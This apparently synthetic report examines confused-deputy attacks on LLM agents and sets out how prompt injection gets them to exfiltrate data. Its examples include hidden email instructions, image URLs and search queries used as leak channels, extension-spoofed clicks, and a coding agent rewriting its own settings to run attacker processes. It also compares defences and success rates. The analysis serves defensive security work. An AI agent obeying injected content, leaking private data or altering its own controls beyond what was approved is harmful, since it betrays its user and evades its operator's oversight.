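# Confused-Deputy Attacks on LLM Agents and the Separation of External Content from Private Data

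## What a confused deputy is and why an LLM agent becomes one

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Ordinary permission checks do not stop the attack, because the program is authorized to make every access it makes. The term comes from a fault in a 1970s operating system, and security researchers now apply it to LLM agents, which are large language models that can call tools such as email, web search or a company database to carry out a task. Many agents read web pages or incoming mail written by strangers while also having permission to read private data and send messages. An attacker who gets text in front of the model may be able to make the agent use those permissions without having any of them.

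### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy*. The note recounts, with inessential details changed, an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare on which features of the programming language people used, and wrote them to a file in SYSX. Tymshare therefore gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

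The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered SYSX, and opened the file. Debugging output overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say which part of this was at fault. The code that wrote debugging output to a file the customer chose was correct until Tymshare granted the licence. To notice the change, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy rejects the obvious patches. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse SYSX either, because some people have legitimate access to that directory.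 Banning only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to extend the ban whenever a new one appeared.

Tymshare tried a new system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing between its own authority and its caller's. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and programs held kinds of authority that had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen boolean operators. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It drew authority from both the customer who ran it and the licence, but could not indicate to the operating system which of the two a given write relied on.

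Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, puts the fault into four conditions. Write a privilege as a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r, and let Priv(p) be the set of privileges that a party p holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U and a deputy D such that

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it;
3. U sends D a request;
4. D executes (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

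In Hardy's case, o is writing and r is the billing file. An operating system can look up who holds which privilege, but Tymshare's did not take into account whose request had caused the write. That was the only difference between the attack and the compiler's proper work.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence applied to everything the compiler did, no matter who had asked for it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this ambient authority, which is authority a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone who is allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program. A program with rights from two sources therefore cannot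 specify which one a request should use.

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. In his design, the compiler holds a capability to the statistics file and to nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler writes statistics with its own capability and debugging output with the customer's. The attack fails because the customer has no capability to the billing file to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name doesn't grant access.

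Keys alone would not have solved the compiler's problem. As Miller and colleagues point out, a program that tries every key on its ring until one opens the door is back in the compiler's position, even though each key is distinct. The deputy is protected when the name of a resource is joined to the right to use it, so that every request carries its own authority. A malicious party then cannot direct the deputy to a resource that the party itself may not use.

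In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks, and check capabilities against it. A program is safe under this definition if, for every memory location the attacker would like to alter, either nothing the attacker does can change the value that ends up there, or the attacker could have written that value directly. Capabilities pass this test in the compiler case, where the attacker supplies the target.

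Capabilities do not prevent a confused-deputy attack when the deputy already holds the right to the target and the attacker only influences what the deputy does with it. In one of the paper's examples, a privileged program copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker cannot. In another, the attacker sets a true-or-false value, and privileged code writes 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on it. In both cases, no one has passed the program a forbidden name, and only code that should hold a capability holds it. To make capabilities sufficient, Rajani and colleagues had to bar privileged code from ever holding a reference to anything the attacker wants to change, which by their own account leaves a language of almost no practical use. In their model, the attack can be prevented by tracking where each value came from, including influence through branches,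 and refusing to write attacker-influenced values to protected locations.

### Instructions that arrive as content

This kind of indirect influence is normal for an LLM agent. The developer's instructions, the user's request, web pages and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), and the model produces its next action from that sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how sources with different levels of trust pass through the same layers of the network, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. In Hardy's story, by contrast, the compiler received the file name as a separate argument and used it only as a file name.

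Developers mark the parts of the sequence with tags around the user's turn and tool output, and they add warnings that retrieved text is untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role tags matter inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and tool output) and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same in every class, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested it on a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning passages scored 85% as "reasoning"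 with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was falsely tagged as user text.

The model thus identified the speaker largely by the style of the text. The gardening test used one small open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models when they placed user-style text under a tool-output tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the level of role confusion measured by the classifier, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest.

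In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that an agent will later read, such as a web page or an email. The model may then obey them. The attacker doesn't need an account on the agent or any contact with its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the attack and demonstrated it on working systems, including Bing Chat.

An instruction in outside text is not an attack in itself. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The recipe gives an oven temperature, and the agent should comply. They therefore define indirect prompt injection by two conditions that must hold together:

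s ∉ S_auth and H(a) = 0

Here s is a source of the instruction that led the agent to take action a, S_auth is the set of authenticated sources, and H is an ideal judge that returns 1 if the action serves the user's objective, given what has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. No one can build that judge exactly, and Siu and colleagues present it as what a defence would have to approximate. The definition shows why a blanket rule against following instructions in external content would be safe but often useless.

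*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists three differences between the agent and the operating-system case. First, the agent decides what to do through a probabilistic process that depends on the prompt, whereas Hardy's compiler handled a file name with fixed code. Second, authority passes through a chain of people, operators, runtimes, sub-agents and services, whereas the Tymshare case involved one compiler and one operating system. Third, the hostile request is embedded in a document, an email or a tool's response instead of being made as an explicit call.

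The review describes one such path. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment, or for data to be sent to someone else. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the request. The service at the end of the chain can verify who called it, but cannot detect that a stranger's email triggered the call.

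Of these differences, the arrival of the request as content weakens Hardy's remedy the most. A capability system can require whoever designates a resource to also present the right to it. An email changes which resources the model designates without formally designating any itself, and the model already holds the rights to those resources.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older fault in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a field on a web page, and the site pastes them into a query that the database then runs. SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years, and parameterised queries fix it by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the visitor's input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that security professionals who know this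 history tend to expect a matching cure for prompt injection. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote it, thinks there is a good chance that none will come. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, but an LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or highlighting which part of a prompt is data, does not build that separation into the underlying technology.

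David C proposes treating the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can mitigate a classical confused deputy, but with an LLM they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. He puts most weight on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and adds that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may not be a good use for an LLM.

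This claim is about the model, and it is persuasive for current models. Whether a system built on a confusable model must be unsafe is a separate question. Surapani and colleagues hold that a strict capability discipline would remove ambient authority from agents by construction, though they found no agent framework that enforces one end to end. Evidence from Rajani and colleagues suggests that even such a discipline would not stop attacks in which outside text only influences a value or the choice of branch.

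### Two meanings of the term

Writers on agents use "confused deputy" for two different attacks, and the remedies differ. In one of them the attacker is the user. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for this case and give it a formal condition. Let R be the set of permitted accesses, so that (x, y) ∈ R means that x may access y. A confused deputy attack occurs when an action reaches a resource s_target such that

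(s_user, s_target) ∉ R and (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

where s_user is the authenticated user who began the task. Their example is an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee may not read the personnel database, but the agent may, because it also does administrative work. If it answers, it has lent the employee its own rights. This is close to Hardy's story, and the principle of the remedy is clear enough: the agent should act with the permissions of the person asking.

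In the other attack, the user is innocent and a third party acts through content the agent reads. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the confused deputy as an agent with legitimate authority that injected content turns toward the attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes such agents from the traditional confused deputy, where it is unclear which party the program is serving. When an agent reads the web, the ambiguity is over what its one legitimate user meant, because the agent cannot reliably tell a request to fetch a page from instructions inside the page. Siu and colleagues would classify this as indirect prompt injection.

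The rest of this report is mainly about attacks that a third party makes through content. These are harder for access control to stop, because limiting the agent to the user's permissions doesn't help when the user already has every permission the attacker needs.

### An agent that reads customer records

OpenAI's developer guide to deep research models, which search many sources and write up what they find, gives the example of an agent that helps a sales team assess potential customers. The agent reads each person's record from the company's internal customer database, then searches the web for public information about them or their employer. An attacker sets up a website that ranks highly for one of the likely searches and hides instructions in a page where human visitors can't see them. The agent fetches the page while the person's record is already in its context. If the model complies,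 it includes the record, with name and email address, in its next search, and the request delivers the data to the attacker's site.

The agent is allowed to take every step here. It may read the record and search, and its job includes writing the search terms. But a search query is text that leaves the company, and the guide warns that the operator of an untrusted server could ask for customer data in the next query. The same guide has developers turn off human approval for the search and fetch tools on connected data servers, on the grounds that both only read.

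The remedies discussed so far do not prevent this leak. The salesperson may read the record and use the web, so an agent limited to the salesperson's permissions would still leak the record. Capabilities do not help either, because the agent properly holds one for the database and one for the search tool, and the attacker has only influenced a value that passes from the database to the search tool. The copying example of Rajani and colleagues shows the same problem in another setting, although their proofs concern protected writes, not leaks.

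Gallo proposes a stricter rule, under which each step in a chain may use only authority that the original request carried, so authority can shrink but never grow. The rule would stop an agent authorised only to summarise a document from following an instruction in it to delete files. In the sales example, however, the original request authorises both reading records and searching, so the rule would allow the leaking search unless the grant also specifies what a query may contain.

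OpenAI accepts that no automated filter will catch every injection and tells developers to add their own controls. These include validating the arguments of each tool call before it runs, and splitting the work into stages so that the model does public research first and opens private records only in a second call, without web access.

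## What disclosed attacks and measurements show

OpenAI's customer-records example is hypothetical, but researchers have produced similar leaks in products already in use. In each of the five cases below, from 2025 and 2026, an attacker could use an agent's own permissions against its user or operator. Four were research demonstrations, and the fifth was large-scale abuse by real attackers, who did not need to hide any instructions.

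### Email in, web request out

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, can read any email or file its user can read. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal this material by sending the user a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The email contained instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the user later asked Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot retrieved the email along with the user's own documents. Its answer then included an image whose web address contained the private data, and the user's program sent that address out when it tried to load the image. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the user only has to ask Copilot an ordinary question.

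EchoLeak got past a classifier for injected prompts, a filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers, and a rule limiting which domains images may load from. The request left through a Microsoft service that the rule allowed. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, and fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published. Reddy and Gujral mention later changes that strip some links and images from incoming external content. They call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The affected product was in real use, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the exploit against a customer.

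ShadowLeak worked in much the same way on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can search the web and, if the user connects it, their Gmail account. The security firm Radware showed that an attacker could email the user hidden instructions, for example in white text. When the user asked for a report on the inbox, the agent read the message, collected personal details and opened a URL on the attacker's server that contained those details. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware saw no sign of real attacks.

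ShadowLeak's outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers (SecurityWeek, *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*), whereas EchoLeak's came from the victim's own program. A company whose employee used the agent ShadowLeak targeted would therefore have found no trace of the leak on its own network.

OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as provided. Radware then found a way to leak data without altering any address, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. OpenAI learned of this second flaw in September 2025 and patched it in mid-December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. In a commentary for SC Media, *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale discusses an injection flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, that became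 public in April 2026. He argues that Microsoft's patch closed one path for stolen data but did not fix the underlying problem. The ShadowLeak sequel supports that view, since the agent was still reading strangers' email while it had access to private data, and the attacker needed only another way to send the data out.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant whose functions included helping people regain access to their Instagram accounts. Attackers used it to take over other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iranian hackers shared on Telegram, in which an attacker asked the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant complied, and the attacker could then reset the password. Hackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US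 Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short account names that could resell for more than half a million dollars.

Meta told Maine's attorney general that the breach had affected 20,225 people. It began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. Whoever took over an account could reach its direct messages, contact details and date of birth, and, according to This Week in Security, any linked accounts. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed. Meta describes the Nebraska count as an upper bound because some people who reset a password may have been the rightful owners. The same is probably true of the national figure.

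This is a confused deputy in Hardy's original sense, where the attacker is the user. The user had no right to reset the password, but the assistant could have a reset link sent. In its letter, Meta maintains that the AI tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. If so, the attacker did not have to trick the model, and a conventional web form with the same missing check would have let attackers take over accounts too. The case is therefore poor evidence that language models are easy to persuade, and better evidence of what can happen when a company gives an assistant power over accounts without verifying who is asking.

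Meta and the hackers both say that accounts with two-factor login were safe. Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the abuse, and it promised to repair the email check before any relaunch. The fix may have taken longer to work than Meta suggested. More users reported losing their accounts the day after a spokesperson declared the issue fixed, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

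### Browser assistants and a coding agent

Four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). One team, from Manifold Security, found that any other extension the user had installed could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The assistant runs certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click came from a person. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because the assistant then reads the data silently.

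In the attack, one program imitated the user and so borrowed the assistant's access, without needing the model to obey text in an email or web page. This makes the case closer to Hardy's compiler than to prompt injection. The weakness affects more than one vendor. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in September that researchers had used a single extension to hijack AI features in five browser products, in some demonstrations reaching files and sensors. There are also routes other than extensions. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a test of seven popular AI browsers, four of which were vulnerable to attacks that trick the agent into handing over personal data.

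A flaw in Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gave an attacker control of the user's machine as well as data. Hyrax (2026) describes a demonstration in which the user approved only fetching a web page. Kiro then changed the file that controls which code it runs and started running the attacker's processes, which sent the machine's name, username and system type to the attacker every ten seconds. A warning sometimes appeared, but the new settings took effect whatever the user answered. Human approval gave no protection here because the user had approved a different action from the one that did the damage. AWS deployed a fix on 3 April 2026 and published its advisory on 22 July.

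### The cases compared

The software developer Simon Willison calls a system a "lethal trifecta" if it combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) applies the term to the Copilot flaw and notes that similar flaws had already been found in about a dozen other products. The table sorts the five cases by these three features.

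| Case | Private data or control reached | External content read | Outward channel | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | The user's emails and files | An outsider's email | Address of an image that loads automatically | Third party, through content; demonstration |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT Deep Research) | The connected Gmail inbox | An outsider's email | Web request from OpenAI's servers | Third party, through content; demonstration |
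| Instagram support assistant | Control of accounts, including direct messages | None beyond the attacker's own chat | Password reset sent to the attacker's email address | Attacker as user; real abuse |
| Claude for Chrome | Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar | None; another extension imitates a click | Reported as unauthorised reading | Attacker posing as the user; demonstration |
| Kiro | The developer's machine and Kiro's own settings | A fetched web page | Processes that report to the attacker | Third party, through content; demonstration |

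Keeping external content away from private data is directly relevant to EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. It would not have protected the Instagram users, because the assistant took its instructions from the person it was serving. In a commentary, Kale distinguishes between checking who is making a request and checking whether anyone asked for it before a system acts. In the Instagram and Claude for Chrome flaws, the system failed to establish who was making the request. An identity check would have found nothing wrong in EchoLeak or ShadowLeak.

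All the confirmed victims in the table come from the Instagram case. Attacks through content have so far produced alarming demonstrations in real products, but much less public evidence of harm to people. This may be because such attacks are rare or seldom work, or because victims do not notice them.

### Leaks that the visible answer does not show

*Silent Egress* measured how much a user would notice. Four researchers at eBay built an agent on a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, and ran it entirely on their own machines. The user always made the same harmless request, to summarise a web page. The agent automatically loaded a preview of the page into the model's context, which also contained sensitive data. The researchers put hostile instructions in the page title, the metadata, the body or the text of a link. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects,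 and whether the instructions called for sending the data in one request or in pieces. They ran each of the sixteen combinations 30 times.

Data reached the researchers' collection server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless. In 120 control runs with benign pages, the agent never contacted the server, so the instructions caused the leaks rather than a quirk of the model. When the agent sent the data in pieces, the first request contained sensitive data in 26.3% of runs, compared with 96.7% when it sent everything at once, so a check on the first request alone would have caught far less. The longer instructions also failed more often.

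The researchers then tested several defences, with 30 runs for each, against a version of the attack that succeeded every time without them. A warning in the system prompt to treat web content as data reduced the success rate to 66.7%. Tags marking the content as untrusted had no effect on their own, but the warning and tags together reduced the rate to 56.7%. A list of permitted domains stopped every leak, even though the model attempted one in all 30 runs. However, the test attack sent data to a domain that was plainly off the list. EchoLeak got its data out through a permitted domain, so such a list is a weaker barrier than the experiment suggests.

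The setup favoured the attacker, so the 88% figure does not estimate what happens in practice. The secret was already in the context, and the system prompt did little more than explain how to call tools. Someone who checked only this agent's answers would have missed nearly all the leaks, and this gap between answers and network traffic carries over better to real use.

A larger comparison suggests that bigger models do better, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that they might do worse because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions more closely.

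### How often models attempt unauthorised calls

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports a test of 27 models in which hostile text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The twelve cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 60.3%, and the fifteen flagship models at 18.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini attempted it in every trial, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview never did.

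These rates measure attempts in a sandbox. A trial counted against a model if the model issued an unauthorised tool call or produced a planted marker, and the test software blocked anything from leaving the sandbox. An attempt does harm only if the software around the model carries it out, but in the same paper's audit, none of three common agent frameworks checked the values in a call by default.

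The difference between the groups is large, but the source gives no confidence interval, and both groups include models with unusually high rates. Mellafe Zuvic also defined the cheaper group by cost and suitability for heavy traffic, without knowing which models companies run. Still, the sweep is a reason to doubt that greater capability makes a model easier to hijack. The result also matters commercially, because a company that handles thousands of support emails a day has a strong incentive to choose a cheaper model. A rate of 0.189 would still be far too high for an agent that can make payments, since an attacker can send many emails.

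Wording had a large effect too. In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude demand for the forbidden action with text that presented the same action as part of the task. The compliance rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large and from 28.3% to 100% for GLM-4.7. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, was an exception and became less likely to comply when the test was in Spanish. All these runs used one author's set of attacks and a single exchange per trial, but they show that a low compliance rate with crude injections can be a poor predictor of how a model will handle careful ones.

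### Injections on the public web

Two large scans suggest that most injections on the public web are still crude. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched for nearly 4,000 known phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Manual checks confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two other sources, which find servers by scanning the internet directly, brought the total to 15,387. The search would have missed injections with unfamiliar wording.

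Few of these injections were attempts to steal anything. Site operators planted about 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, and comments and other user posts accounted for under 2%. Many were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content, detect bots or improve someone's reputation. About 70% of them were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. Some, such as a notice asking AI systems not to copy a page, may not count as attacks under Siu and colleagues' definition.

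Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections in 5,200 trials, asking 13 models to summarise a page. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. These rates are far below those in Mellafe Zuvic's sweep, probably in large part because of the quality of the attacks. Most of the text Khodayari and colleagues collected came from a few dozen reused templates, whereas Mellafe Zuvic fitted each attack to the user's task.

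Google scanned Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data and some that would have deleted files. Most appeared to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Detections in the malicious category nevertheless rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gives no absolute number, so the increase may be from a very low base. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and no scan of public pages can cover private email, which carried the hostile text in both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

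Some recent reports suggest more serious intent. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported live injections in its monitoring data, including the first attempt it had observed to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Such an attacker wants to use the reviewer's power to approve an advertisement and needs no private data. By August, criminals were developing injection tools aimed specifically at AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

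## The view that the model should learn to resist

In a prompt injection, the model follows a stranger's instructions, so the most direct remedy is to teach it whose instructions to follow. An office assistant opens letters from strangers every day without carrying out the demands in them. An agent with similar judgement could have access to its inbox, browser and customer database at the same time. OpenAI's sales agent would read the attacker's page, ignore the hidden text and continue its research, and its operator would not have to remove a tool or rule out a task.

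Judgement also covers cases that no rule-writer foresaw. A fixed rule that allowed harmless instructions like those in Siu and colleagues' recipe would have to describe in advance every kind of instruction a user might want an agent to take from a page. A model that understands the request can decide as it reads.

Models have also improved quickly. Anthropic tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in these tests, according to VentureBeat. Two months later, the rate for Claude Mythos Preview was 0.43%, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results. An operator can get this gain by switching models, without redesigning the agent. In Mellafe Zuvic's sweep, flagship models attempted far fewer forbidden calls than cheap ones, which fits the same trend.

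### Ranking instructions by source

To build this judgement into a model, developers train it to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions usually rank above the user's. Text from tools has no authority of its own, so the model may use it as information but should not follow instructions in it unless the user's request calls for that. Developers train the model on many conversations in which sources conflict, and reward responses that follow the higher-ranked one.

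OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, the training aimed to make the model resist malicious instructions while preserving its ability to complete legitimate tasks. A model trained only to resist such instructions could score perfectly by ignoring everything it reads.

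Because training changes the model itself, the protection can carry over to tools and tasks that the developer never tested. But ranking instructions by source helps only if the model can identify the source of each passage, and Ye and colleagues found that models do this largely by style. A model may therefore give a stranger's text the rank of a user's if it is written in the same style. The model can also refuse an instruction in a document that the user wanted it to follow. Ranking instructions also does not settle which facts to believe. An agent may act on a false figure from a web page even if the page contains no instructions.

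### Marking external content

Marking changes the prompt without changing the model. The developer's software puts tags around external text, or alters the text throughout, for instance by placing a special character between words, so that every part looks different from the user's request. David C cites a Microsoft finding that such techniques make injection harder, and thinks even simple tags can help.

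The gain from marking external content can be small, as in the *Silent Egress* experiment. A tag is only more text for the model to interpret, and a model that has never learned what the tag means is likely to treat the marked passage like any other text. Marking therefore probably works best with a model trained to respect it.

Written warnings have the same weakness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and three similar systems. These agents keep their standing instructions in text files, which usually include warnings against prompt injection. Only the model applies those warnings, so text that enters the context later can override them.

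### Screening with a classifier

A classifier is a separate model that sorts text into suspicious and harmless. It can screen external content before the agent reads it, which protects even an agent that would follow malicious instructions from whatever the classifier removes. It can also check each tool call the agent proposes. According to Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, Google has added real-time screening to Gemini 4 Argon, which became generally available to developers in October 2026.

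A screen on incoming text misses attacks that look like ordinary writing, as Microsoft's classifier missed EchoLeak. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. A screen on tool calls can catch an attack whose wording looked innocent, since it examines what the agent is about to do. It has trouble with harmful calls that resemble the agent's normal work, such as the sales agent's search that leaked data.

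False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose a classifier catches every injection and wrongly flags only one clean page in a thousand. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about eight pages in a million, so an agent reading a million such pages would get about eight correct warnings and a thousand false ones. The true frequency is probably higher, and injections would be more common in an inbox under attack. Still, an operator whose agent keeps stopping for harmless pages will be tempted to loosen the filter.

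Safeguards around a model can nevertheless greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 80.41% of cases without safeguards and 7.43% with them, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 55.41% to 4.05%.

### Published figures

The labs now publish resistance figures with each major model, but they use different tests. OpenAI reports how often the model resists, averaged over all queries. On indirect injections generated with GPT-Red, this figure rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models do too well on them.

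Anthropic's results include a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and never succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Digital Applied (2026) reports that on coding tasks, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

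GPT-6 Sol did less well than Astra. It resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*) but 99.99% of direct ones, in which the user tries to override the developer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap in an earlier model. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because they arrive in third-party content, which an agent has to read closely and largely use to do its job, while direct attacks come openly from the user.

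| Model and date of results | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Operating a computer | 1 | 0.43% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
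| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Indirect injection, GPT-Red | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Indirect injection | Overall rate | 2.87% | Cross |

A reader cannot rank the companies from this table, because a rate per query and a rate within 15 attempts measure different things. Small gaps within one test also mean little. Claude Mythos 5 scored 2.6% on the Gray Swan benchmark and Fable 5 scored 2.8%, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that each Mythos and Fable pair in the series is the same underlying model with different safeguards. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is much larger than this 0.2-point gap.

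Even if no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of all attacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but newer models are not necessarily more robust. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance while preparing the GPT-6.2 models and adjusted their refusal boundaries in response. A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get forbidden help, so this is only indirect evidence about injection. It shows that a more capable model can become less resistant to a related kind of attack.

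### Many attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send hundreds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At GPT-6 Astra's rate of p = 0.0021, an attacker has a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, a 50% chance in 330, and an 88% chance in 1,000. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 0.0287, a 50% chance takes only 24 attempts. Training that cuts the rate to a fourteenth therefore makes the attacker send about fourteen times as many messages for the same chance of success. This is a real obstacle, but hardly a prohibitive one for an attacker who sends email automatically.

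The formula assumes independent attempts, each with the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. For Opus 4.6, with p = 0.178, it predicts a 79% chance of a breach after eight attempts and near certainty after 200, but Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200. The single-attempt rate was probably an average over easy and hard scenarios, so repeated attacks soon broke the easy ones but rarely succeeded against the rest. The test may also have been small, since 11 scenarios out of 14 would give 78.6%.

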